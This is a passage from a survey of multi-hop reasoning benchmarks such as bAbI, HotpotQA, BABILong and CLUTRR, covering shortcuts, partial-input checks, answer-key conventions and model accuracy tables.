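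The table compares ordinary test questions with mixed ones, after training on the original data from two, seven or twelve tasks. EntNet and STM are networks designed for tasks like bAbI. RoBERTa and T5 are transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. The seven-task and twelve-task mixtures include many more kinds of combination than the two-task mixture. RoBERTa has no twelve-task score because some of those tasks need answers that it could not copy from the story.

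| Training tasks | Test questions | EntNet | STM | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Ordinary | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Two | Mixed | 72.0 | 67.6 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Seven | Ordinary | 96.8 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Seven | Mixed | 22.2 | 26.7 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| Twelve | Ordinary | 96.2 | 99.3 | – | 99.5 |
| Twelve | Mixed | 32.0 | 35.7 | – | 67.4 |

The four models score almost the same on the original tasks, but the mixed questions show a large gap between the pretrained transformers and the networks built for bAbI. Tamari and colleagues also checked whether the new test better predicts how well models read ordinary text. Across 20 existing models, scores on the seven-task mixture had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on SQuAD, compared with −0.4 to 0.08 for the original tasks.

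They then tried to improve T5's training. Adding extra questions about where people and objects were more than tripled the twelve-task training set, to 369,000 questions, but raised T5's score on mixed questions only from 67.4% to 72.2%. A more varied set of just 25,000 questions, many of which needed several supporting facts, raised it to 84.8%. On the seven-task mixture, varied training brought T5 to 95.8%. Making the questions more varied helped much more than adding more of them, although the varied set still left out the combinations being tested.

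The remaining errors suggest that T5 did not build a consistent picture of the story. It was often right when asked where a person was, but wrong when the same question was asked in yes/no form. On some yes/no questions about "either/or" statements, its accuracy was close to zero, far worse than guessing. Even with harder combinations, it may still be possible to guess the answer from part of the input, so users of the generator would still need a partial-input check.

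### Stating the rules as well as the facts

Failures on bAbI and CLUTRR are hard to diagnose because the model has to learn the rules before it can apply them. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) removed that part of the problem with a test called RuleTaker, which puts both the facts and the rules in the prompt, in English, and changes them from one prompt to the next. For example, the prompt might contain the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and rough people are green. The model must judge whether "Bob is green" is true or false. Any statement that can't be proved from the prompt counts as false.

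The generator invents up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and picks questions from the results. The rules have no connection with the real world, so knowledge of actual people or colours doesn't help a model. Half the answers are "true", so guessing scores 50%. Difficulty depends on proof depth, the number of rules that must be applied one after another. Depth differs from chain length because a proof can apply several rules to a single fact, as in the proof that Bob is green, which has a depth of two but uses only one fact.

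Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa on proofs up to a given depth and then tested it on deeper ones. The table gives accuracy in %.

| Deepest proof in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (looking up stated facts) | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

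The model trained only on look-ups learned to label every statement false unless the prompt stated it. Most of the deeper questions were about true conclusions, so it scored worse than guessing on them. A model trained up to depth three still worked at depth five. This is much better than the CLUTRR prototype's fall to zero on longer chains, but Clark and colleagues tested only two steps beyond the training depth, and their model didn't have to learn any rules.

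They also used a finer version of the partial-input check. For each true conclusion, they deleted one sentence that every proof of it needed, which should change the answer from true to false. The model changed its answer 81% of the time, so in about a fifth of cases it still accepted a conclusion that no longer followed. Its 99% accuracy on ordinary questions did not reveal this failure. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence, the model correctly kept its answer in over 99% of cases.

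This control requires artificial language. When crowd workers rewrote the facts and rules in their own words, the best model trained only on the artificial sentences scored 66.6%. A model also trained on rewritten examples scored 98.8% on rewordings it hadn't seen. Many randomly generated puzzles are also fairly easy compared with the hardest ones the rules can express. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) describes how to build harder sets of facts and rules from 3SAT, a family of logic puzzles that no known method solves quickly in every case.

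### Testing one piece of logic at a time

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tests models on the logical words of English rather than on proofs. It uses templates to generate pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if Dave has only visited Israel, it follows that he didn't visit Russia. Six sets of pairs, called the logic fragments, cover negation, "and", "every" and "some", counting, conditionals and comparisons of height. Two more sets cover replacing a word with a more general or more specific one, such as "dog" with "poodle".

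The prompt contains every fact but usually no rule, because the rule is the meaning of a word like "only". A model could have learned that meaning from ordinary text. The conditional pairs are an exception, since their first sentence states an if–then rule. Names and places in the test never appear in training, and CLUTRR takes the same precaution by using new families.

The team ran partial-input checks before drawing conclusions. On the six logic fragments, always choosing the most common label scored 34.6%. A small network scored 44.3% from the first sentence alone and 49.3% from the second alone, so the templates leak some information. The same kind of network scored only 52.0% from both sentences, so this information was far from enough to solve the task.

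After training on large general collections of sentence pairs, BERT scored 47.3% on the logic fragments. Further training on a small number of generated examples, which often took only minutes, raised this to 98.0% and lowered its score on one of the general collections by about 1.3 points. The low first score therefore reflects BERT's earlier training rather than a limit on what it could learn. But the 98.0% is weak evidence of logical ability, because the test used the same templates as the extra training, and Richardson and colleagues leave open how far such learning generalises.

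The fragments give a clearer diagnosis than bAbI, since a low score on one fragment points to a weakness in one kind of inference. But most of the pairs need little chaining, so they are a weak test of whether a model can combine many facts.

### Questions that people write about real text

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives up most of this control to get real text and varied questions. Links between Wikipedia articles were used to find pairs of related paragraphs, and crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions that each needed both paragraphs in a pair. In "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the bridge entity, which links the two paragraphs, is Thom Yorke. Other questions compare two things, such as whether two bands have the same number of members. In the standard setting, the prompt contains the two needed paragraphs and eight distractors that share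 words with the question.

The model has to learn from examples which connections between paragraphs count, because no one states the rules. It may also have learned some of the answers already, since the paragraphs describe real people and places. Workers marked the sentences that support each answer, so researchers can test whether a model finds the right evidence. The team's best model initially scored 59.0 F1, while people scored 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

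Yang and colleagues judged that only 6 of 100 sampled questions could be answered from a single paragraph. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) found many more. They built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the one it scores highest, so it cannot combine information from two paragraphs. It reached 67.1 F1, close to the 69.8 of the best system then on the leaderboard.

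One of Min and colleagues' examples asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The question is meant to take two steps, from the reserve to the bonobo and from the bonobo to its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without looking up the reserve. The model still scored 52.1 when they cut every question to five words starting from "what", "who" or a similar word.

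People can take the same shortcut. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions, and others who were missing one of the two needed paragraphs scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed two hops. Another 35 were easy because of weak distractors, 26 contained more clues than necessary, and 8 were one-hop questions. They excluded the other 4 because of faulty answers. This count differs from the original 6% partly because Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning behind the questions, while Min and colleagues asked whether a reader choosing among the ten paragraphs could answer without all of that reasoning.

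Another experiment, in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), supports the same conclusion. A model that processed each sentence separately could locate the answer to more than half the questions in HotpotQA. The paper notes that this may overstate how much a model can do with single-hop reasoning, because one sentence can contain several plausible answers.

Better distractors may not remove the shortcut, because a model trained on them can recover much of its lost score. Min and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia paragraphs similar to each question and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most convincing. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after training on questions with distractors of this kind. A designer who tests a new version of a dataset only with a model trained on the old one could easily conclude, wrongly,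 that the shortcut is gone.

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a leaderboard for models that can read hundreds of thousands of tokens, includes a version of HotpotQA. Adding more text does not automatically remove the weakness. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model still scored 53.1 when they gave it the two needed paragraphs among 500 others.

### Hiding bAbI facts in long books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) inserts the sentences of each bAbI story, in order, between sentences from old books. The combined text can be any length, and the ready-made sets run up to 10 million tokens. The hops, rules and answers stay the same, but a model now also has to find a few short sentences scattered through the text and keep track of their order.

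The team tested 34 models, mostly without training them on the task, and treated 85% accuracy as satisfactory. With no filler text, the median model scored 99% on the one-fact task, 64% on the two-fact task and 38% on the three-fact task. Tasks that specially trained networks had solved by 2021 were still hard for general language models given only a few examples.

With filler, most models could handle the one-fact task up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B could handle it up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 70B up to 64,000. On the two-fact task, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed satisfactorily without filler, and no model did with it. On the three-fact task, the best scores were below 80%. Kuratov and colleagues concluded that popular models effectively used only 10–20% of the text they could accept.

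Retrieval, in which a search program picks out relevant passages for the model to read, did not solve the problem. In one example, the text says that Mary got the milk and then that she travelled to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The search finds the first fact but can easily miss the second, which doesn't mention milk. With retrieval, models scored about 60% on questions that needed one fact and worse than guessing on those that needed two or three. In 2026, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* reported a smaller comparison on 200 BABILong questions of up to 4,000 tokens. All three models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages, although the margins of error overlapped.

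Training on the task itself worked much better. Small models with a recurrent memory, which read a text in segments and carry a summary forward, learned from texts of up to 16,000 tokens and kept high accuracy on texts of millions of tokens. Kuratov and colleagues take this as proof that the tasks are solvable. It is weaker evidence that the models reason, because a model trained on thousands of bAbI stories can learn the cues that Kaushik and Lipton found. It can also learn to pick out bAbI's short, repetitive sentences from the books' prose.

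According to *Voltic* (2026), the official scoring program checks whether the right word appears anywhere in the reply before the first full stop. If so, a reply that named two places could pass. The questions also differ somewhat between text lengths, so a fall in accuracy from one length to the next may partly reflect different questions.

Scores from 2026 depend heavily on the kind of model. In February, *STILL* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with several methods that limit how much text its attention can store. The best method scored 100% on one-fact questions without filler and 10% at 4,000 tokens. Also that month, *LUCID* (2026) reported that a new form of attention, after training on BABILong, averaged 21–25% over five tasks at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Both papers tested experimental designs, so their results are a poor guide to the leading models.

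The evidence on leading models is mixed. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (June 2026) describes the three-fact task as unsaturated even for them, meaning that scores still have room to rise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BABILong* page, which collects the answers of 83 models and model versions, marks the benchmark as saturated. Both can be right if models have saturated the other tasks but not the three-fact task. On 3 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI released *StateBench*, a newer test of the same skill, which measures how well models keep track of people and things as they change over a long document.

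## What CLUTRR scores since 2019 measure

To answer a CLUTRR question, a system has to read the story, combine the facts and give the word in the answer key. In the story about Brett and Jim, it could miss that Boyd is Frank's brother, decide that a brother's son is a cousin, or answer "grandchild" where the key has "grandson". A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors. Since 2019, researchers have run the benchmark in several forms, some of which leave the system less to do. Comparing the scores shows roughly where the errors come from.

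| What the system receives | Who combines the facts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The family graph | The system | Combining, answer key |
| The facts, one plain sentence each | The system | Mostly combining, answer key |
| The story | A program with the benchmark's rules | Reading |
| The story | The system | Reading, combining, answer key |

A story in which a crowd worker swapped two names counts as a reading problem here, because the text then states a wrong fact.

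### Starting from the family graph

The 2019 graph network became less accurate on chains longer than those in its training data. Newer systems have mostly overcome this. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, name Conditional Theorem Provers, from 2020, as one of the first methods to get nearly every CLUTRR answer right. An ordinary logic program applies a rule to a fact only when the relation names in both are the same. The theorem provers instead use a degree of match, which training can adjust gradually, so they can learn their rules from examples. They are slow, and R5 (2022) and NCRL (2023) later did similar work more efficiently.

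The Edge Transformer (2021) changes the transformer itself, keeping a list of numbers for each pair of items instead of each token. It updates the list for Brett and Boyd by combining the lists for Brett and Frank and for Frank and Boyd, and it can do the same with any other third person. The kinship rules work the same way, deriving the relation between two people from their relations to a third. Das and colleagues report somewhat lower CLUTRR results for it than for the theorem provers, R5 and NCRL, but its design doesn't limit it to following a single path through the family.

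In November 2026, Mohsenvand published a small attention block of the same general kind, the one that solves all 826 test stories of five to ten facts from the graph. For every ordered pair of people, the block keeps a yes/no entry for each of 20 relation words. On each pass, it tries everyone else in the story as a link between the two and fills in whatever its rules allow. The first pass can join two stated facts, the second can join two results of the first, and so on, so four passes could be enough for a chain of ten. Because the block tries every link, it still finds the answer when one order of combining facts leads to a dead end, such as a son's nephew.

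The block has to learn which pairs of relations produce which third relation. With 20 relation words there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible rules, of which 62 are correct. The generator's 16 rules ignore gender, so "a child's child is a grandchild" covers four of the 62: a son's son, a son's daughter, a daughter's son and a daughter's daughter. The block learned its rules from the answers to two-fact stories, and in each of six runs the final version learned exactly the 62 correct rules.

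Mohsenvand's earlier versions show that a score on short stories can reveal little. One version switched on all 8,000 rules and got 6.7% of the test stories right. Another learned the 62 correct rules along with about 100 wrong ones and scored between 46.6% and 62.9%. The failure did not show on his development stories, which were no longer than the training stories. He scored four versions on the test stories before settling on the last, so some of the perfect result reflects knowledge of the test. The rule table is better evidence than the score, since anyone can compare it with the benchmark's rules.

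These systems can therefore combine CLUTRR facts almost perfectly when given the facts as a graph, at least for chains of up to ten facts. A high score on the graph version no longer distinguishes good systems from each other, and it doesn't measure how well a system reads text.

### Writing out a proof

In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained transformer language models to solve CLUTRR-style problems about family relationships and generate proofs in English. The researchers checked both the logic of the proofs and the final answers. The models had trouble with proofs longer than those in training, but improved after training on longer and more exhaustive ones.

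Proofs that work forwards from the facts were easier for the models to write, but the models generalised better with proofs that work backwards from the conclusion. Models that Gontier and colleagues trained to answer without any proof did better on the longer problems than models that had to write one. Writing a proof gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake, and later steps build on any false one. Gontier and colleagues suggested that transformers have efficient internal strategies that are harder to interpret. Written reasoning has since clearly helped large pretrained models on CLUTRR, so the 2020 result probably applies more to small models trained for one task than to transformers in general.

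### Language models reading the stories

Scores are much lower when the system has to read the prose. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tested five language models on about 3,000 CLUTRR stories. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B. Each model wrote out its reasoning and had to choose one of 21 relation words.

Chen and Ma used three setups. In the first, the model did the whole task. In the second, the model only listed the facts in the story, and a program found a path between the two people and combined the relations along it, using a rule table that the team had checked against the benchmark's own rules. In the third, the model did the reasoning, and a program checked each step against the same rule table, corrected any that broke a rule, and had the model continue from there. The results table gives accuracy in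 % by chain length.

| Model | Set-up | 2–3 facts | 4–5 facts | 6–7 facts | 8–10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Model alone | 89 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model lists facts, program combines | 93 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model reasons, program corrects | 93 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model alone | 87 | 74 | 65 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model lists facts, program combines | 89 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
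| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model reasons, program corrects | 90 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Model alone | 57 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Model lists facts, program combines | 75 | 71 | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Model reasons, program corrects | 73 | 73 | 67 | 62 |

GPT-5.4 fell from 89% to 60% as the chains grew, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 87% to 57%. A steady error rate of about one fact in twenty would account for most of the decline, whatever causes the errors, so long chains need not pose any special difficulty. If every fact carries the same chance of an error that spoils the answer, GPT-5.4's 89% on the shortest stories corresponds to getting about 95.5% of facts right. Over nine facts, the middle of the longest range, that rate gives 0.955^9, or 66%, not far above the actual 60%. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicts 60%, against an actual 57%.

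On the longest stories, using a program to combine the facts raised the small model Qwen's score from 19% to 47%. The two larger models gained only about 10 points and still missed roughly a third of the answers, although the program could not misapply a rule. Chen and Ma attribute the remaining errors mainly to mistakes in listing the facts and building the graph. In a long story, the model has to list every link in the chain correctly, and one wrong link is enough to make the answer wrong.

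The correcting program did better than the combining program on long stories because it kept whatever the model had understood correctly. Some of its gain may only reflect the benchmark's conventions. The rule table follows them, so the program also overwrote any step where the model's view of kinship was reasonable but differed from the answer key.

Chen and Ma sorted the faulty steps into four types. The small models most often applied a wrong rule, drawing the wrong conclusion from the right two relations. This accounted for 43–49% of their errors, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About three quarters of the larger models' errors were failures to reverse a relation. The Brett story needs such a reversal at its first step, and a model that carries "father" forward will get the next step wrong even if it knows every kinship rule. Such errors fall somewhere between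 misreading a fact and combining facts wrongly. The models almost never invented a fact.

### A similar ceiling for very different models

In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of models on 1,049 stories from a published CLUTRR test set, which have chains of two to ten facts. They also replaced the bare pair of names with an English question. Their method has the model list the facts, finds every path between the two people, and works out an answer for each path. The table gives accuracy in % when they asked for the answer directly, when the prompt contained worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and when the model only listed the facts and a logic program applied exact rules. GPT-5 appears twice because users can set how much it reasons before it answers.

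| Model | Asked directly | Worked examples | Facts listed, exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.2 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.2 | 52.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.9 | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 57.6 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 57.4 | 67.6 |
| o1-mini | 58.4 | 61.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 28.6 | 55.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 73.2 | 70.2 | 72.3 |

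When asked directly, GPT-5 got 73.2% of the stories right with medium reasoning and 28.6% of the same stories right with minimal reasoning. When a program combined the facts instead, the gap between the two settings shrank from about 45 points to 7. Most of what GPT-5 gained by reasoning longer was therefore in combining the facts, which the program could also do.

In the last column, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 65% and 72% once the rules were exact, even though their scores when asked directly ranged from 24% to 73%. If misreading were only a matter of ability, the stronger models should have scored higher than the weaker ones. A shared cause seems likely. It could be faulty stories, since a sentence that names the wrong father misleads every model, or the way the method lists and connects the facts. The rules themselves are an unlikely cause, because in Mohsenvand's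 results they solve nearly every story from the graph.

The method of listing facts can affect scores as much as the model does. Zhang and colleagues also ran LLM-ASP, Yang, Ishay and Lee's earlier combination of a language model and a logic program. It scored 56.7% with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5 it scored 44.0% at medium reasoning and 2.3% at minimal reasoning, which is worse than guessing. The 2.3% does not measure how well GPT-5 understands family relationships.

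Mohsenvand tested the reading step on text using Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, without changing its weights. The model named 88.6% of the stated relations correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read ten facts correctly about 30% of the time (0.886¹⁰). It also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story didn't connect. When the block treated every reading as certain, it got 34.6% of the stories right, about the same as the language model reasoning step by step on its own (33.3%). Weighing each reading by the model's confidence and keeping the best-supported derivation raised the block's score to 56.5%.

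Mohsenvand then trained a small add-on, using only the stories' final answers, to turn the language model's internal numbers into relations. Accuracy rose again, to 64.6%, but the add-on identified only 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, fewer than the model had without it. It had started to use relation words that never occur in the stories as codes, which the rule table happened to turn into right answers. Mohsenvand calls this a reasoning shortcut. A CLUTRR score can therefore rise even when fewer of the relations stated in the story are identified correctly.

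All of these models have successors. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from early 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Mohsenvand gave that model 128 problems from a benchmark of textbook algorithms, written out as text, and it solved 127 without tools. The largest graph problems took about 3,800 to 23,600 output tokens each. This isn't a CLUTRR result, but it makes it risky to treat 60% on long family stories as the limit of current models.

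### Answers that real kinship leaves open

Even a model that reads and reasons well can lose points because the answer key assumes things that the story doesn't say. Jwa and colleagues examined 4,361 CLUTRR questions with chains of two to eight facts and found that about 47% involve at least one of four combinations of family relations that have more than one possible answer. CLUTRR assumes that the grandparent of a person's child is that person's parent, that the child's uncle or aunt is that person's sibling, that a spouse's child is the person's own child, and that a spouse's grandchild is the person's own grandchild. The first two could instead be in-laws, and the last two could be step-relations.

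In the story about Wayne and Henry, for example, with the worker's mistake corrected, Henry's daughter Kathleen is the aunt of Wayne's son Howard. The answer key lists Henry as Wayne's "father" because CLUTRR's rules make Kathleen Wayne's sister. But she might be the sister of Howard's mother, which would make Henry Wayne's father-in-law. She could also be the wife of Wayne's brother, in which case English has no ordinary word for what Henry is to Wayne. All three families fit the story. "Father-in-law" is among the 22 permitted answers, but a model that chooses it because Kathleen could be the sister of Howard's mother is marked wrong.

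Two children of the same parent might be half-siblings, which rules out some further combinations. Under this stricter reading, Jwa and colleagues found only 330 questions, all with two facts, whose answers still hold.

They also measured how much the four open combinations lower scores. They gave three models that reason before answering, including GPT-5, 264 questions with the facts listed one per sentence, which left little prose to misread. The models got 99% to 100% right on the 133 questions without any of the four combinations and 84% to 86% on the other 131, where a program using the benchmark's rules got 98.5%. With the facts listed this way, the models could combine them almost without error, and nearly all their lost points came from questions where only one answer to an open combination counts as correct.

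This could explain part of the fall with chain length, because a longer chain has more places for an open combination, but it probably can't explain all of it. Even if every long question contained an open combination and no short one did, an effect of about 15 points would explain only about half of the drop from the shortest stories to the longest, which was about 30 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimate is rough, since a long chain can contain several open combinations, and the two experiments used different models and different kinds of text. Chen and Ma's error types suggest the same thing. A model that answers "sister-in-law" where the table has "sister" has drawn a different conclusion from the right facts, so the step belongs in the wrong-rule group, which was small for both large models.

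Unstated conventions lower scores much more when a model may decline to answer. Jwa and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same 264 questions with a prompt that let it reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory. It got 44.7% right and called 52.7% of the consistent sets of facts insufficient. When the team added CLUTRR's conventions and its 16 rules to the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 89.0% and it called only 9.8% insufficient. So the low score mostly reflected GPT-5's reluctance to guess at unstated conventions. In Wayne's case, refusing to choose is arguably the best answer. Researchers who want to measure how well a model combines facts would do better to state the rules in the prompt, though this changes the test, since the model no longer has to supply the rules from its weights.

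Mohsenvand's block missed nine of the 1,048 stories in one test set, all of them short, because the benchmark's own rules give two different relations for each. Even a perfect solver can only guess which of the two is in the answer key. These stories are less than 1% of the set, so they matter little for most comparisons, but they make 100% a slightly unfair target.

Researchers also differ in how strictly they score answers. Zhang and colleagues let a method give several relations and counted the answer as right if any of them matched, because some stories have more than one defensible answer. This rule gives credit to a system that notices the ambiguity in Wayne's family and answers both "father" and "father-in-law", but also to one that hedges without understanding the story. Chen and Ma accepted only single-word answers, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

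### The same families in nonsense words

A model may have learned so much from English text about how words like "aunt", "nephew" and "grandmother" go together that it can answer kinship questions with little combining of facts. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested this with 500 family problems, each written once in ordinary words and once in invented ones. These are new problems with short chains, not CLUTRR stories, and a program states the facts plainly instead of in crowd-written prose.

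In the ordinary version of one pair, Ben is Eric's parent, Julia and Ben are siblings, and the question is what Julia is to Eric. The other version defines "nuk" as "is a parent of" and "wug" as "are siblings", then gives the facts as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). Both versions give everyone's gender in plain English, and the answer to both is "aunt". Since the prompt defines every invented word, a solver who understands the definitions has the same problem to solve in both versions.

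Pashby tested two Qwen models from Alibaba and two Gemma models from Google. The table gives their percentage accuracy when they answered immediately and when they could first reason for up to 512 tokens.

| Model | Ordinary words, answer-only | Nonsense words, answer-only | Ordinary words, with reasoning | Nonsense words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
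| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

When they answered at once, all four models scored 5 to 36 points higher with ordinary words than with nonsense words. When they could reason first, the gaps nearly closed, and for the three smaller models this was mainly because their scores on nonsense words rose. With only 32 tokens for reasoning, every model did worse on nonsense words than with no separate reasoning, perhaps because the software cut the reasoning off partway through.

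In another pair, Adam is married to Kevin and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right when the puzzle used ordinary words. When it used nonsense words, three answered "husband", which is what Adam is to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law". The three seem to have used the definition of the marriage word correctly and then stopped, or lost track of which two people the question was about.

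A gap in accuracy does not show which step failed. The nonsense versions are longer, use a bracket notation, and sometimes give the facts in a different order. Pashby acknowledges that a model might combine relations the same way in both versions but have more trouble first translating "wug" into "sibling". The result still matters for interpreting CLUTRR, whose stories all use familiar kinship words. An answer-only score on these stories may overstate how well a model would handle new relations it knew only from definitions.

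The size of the gap also varies with the kind of relation. For Qwen3.8-Max, which did best of the four when answering immediately, almost all of the gap came from problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. On the other 434 problems the gap was 1.4 points, which is small enough to be chance.

### Listing the possible answers

Pashby counted any answer outside a list of 15 relation words as wrong, so some errors in the experiment were not mistakes about families. When Qwen3.8-27B had to answer immediately, only 394 of its 500 answers to the ordinary versions and 253 of its answers to the nonsense versions were on the list. The rest were often other kinship words, such as "sister" or the gender-neutral "grandchild". Among the answers on the list, accuracy was 82.0% for ordinary words and 57.3% for nonsense words, though the model may have given these answers mainly on the easier problems.

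He therefore ran a second experiment on harder problems with distracting extra facts, and changed only the instructions for answering. In one version, the model had to supply an English relation word without a list to choose from. In another, the prompt listed the 15 possible words. In the third, the prompt assigned each word a letter and the model replied with a letter. The models did not reason before answering. Accuracy is again in %.

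| Model | How the model answers | Ordinary words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Own choice of word | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Word from a list | 95.6 | 91.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Letter from a list | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Own choice of word | 61.2 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Word from a list | 78.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Letter from a list | 87.2 | 89.0 |

Adding the list of relation words to the prompt raised both models' scores on the nonsense words by 35 points or more, with the facts unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B then did better with nonsense words than with ordinary ones, reversing the earlier gap. The list rules out invalid answers, and it may also remind the model which familiar concepts the nonsense words stand for. The experiment can't separate these effects. Either way, two CLUTRR scores can differ a great deal because only one prompt contained the list. Chen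 and Ma restricted the models to a fixed set of words, as did Jwa and colleagues. Without the list, a low score may partly reflect answers that weren't valid words, so researchers need to check for these before treating the score as a failure to reason.

### Problems that no single path solves

CLUTRR also leaves out reasoning that needs more than one path between two people. Each of its rules joins two neighbouring relations into one, so a solver only has to find a path between the two people in the question and reduce it to a single relation. Das and colleagues argue that the most successful systems have this procedure built into their design, so their high scores are weaker evidence of general reasoning than they seem.

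Suppose Ann is Pat's sister, Pat is Todd's parent, and Pat is Wes's mother. The path from Ann to Todd runs through Pat and shows that Ann is Todd's aunt. To conclude that she is his maternal aunt, a solver also needs to know that Pat is a woman, which only the fact about Wes shows. Wes is not on any path between Ann and Todd, so a system that looks only at such paths never uses that fact.

Das and colleagues built the NoRA benchmark around such problems. Its stories are lists of facts rather than prose, and they cover where people live, work and go to school as well as how they are related. Some facts are deliberately ambiguous. In one example, John is Mary's child, goes to school with Eve and lives in Rome. Mary's colleague Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. Under NoRA's rules, schoolmates are underage and underage children live in the same place as their parents, so Mary lives in Rome.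 Colleagues also live in the same place, so Bob lives in Rome too. A system has to learn these rules from examples, and an answer counts only if it contains every relation that follows and no others.

The benchmark measures how far a problem departs from a single path by counting the facts in its solution that are not on any path between the two people. The training problems had at most two such facts, and one group of test problems had three or more. Edge Transformers did best overall. They solved 80% to 90% of new problems as hard as those in training, and between 4% and 11% of the problems with more off-path facts. No other system did better on that second group.

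The low scores might have come from the random way Das and colleagues generated the problems, so they made a second version in which they built every test problem by joining training problems. A system that could recombine what it had learned should be able to solve all of them. The systems still did badly on problems with many off-path facts. Most of them also struggled on a third data set, which was about drugs, genes and diseases instead of people.

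Ambiguous facts caused surprisingly little trouble on NoRA. Das and colleagues traced this to shortcuts that solve most of the ambiguous problems without considering the alternatives. On another test, which requires going back and forth over the same facts, systems did better with ambiguous facts than without them, although the team had expected the opposite.

o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, received all the rules and two worked examples in the prompt, so it only had to apply the rules. It was almost perfect when every needed fact lay on a path between the two people. When a problem required three facts that were not on such a path and seven steps of inference, it got none right. It did slightly better on some longer problems, but only because they had shortcuts that made them easier.

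## The 2020 experiment that took the facts out of the prompt

Kassner and colleagues asked whether a model can combine facts that appeared at different times in its training. They name CLUTRR, bAbI, RuleTaker and the logic fragments as tests that include the facts with the question, and write that human inference "does not require that all relevant facts are explicitly repeated". Somebody who learned years ago that Togo borders Ghana can work out today that Ghana borders Togo. The team did not test this claim about people, which appeals to everyday experience.

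### Why they trained a model from scratch

An existing model asked about the real world in a closed-book test may have already read the answer. The team's Google searches returned 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". If a model completes both sentences correctly, nobody can tell whether it derived one from the other or had seen both.

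Kassner and colleagues saw a different problem with benchmarks like CLUTRR and HotpotQA. Researchers usually take a pretrained model, add a new component for the task, and train it on the benchmark's examples. If the combined system does well, the reasoning could come from the pretrained model or the new component, or the system could be using shortcuts like those revealed by partial-input checks in bAbI.

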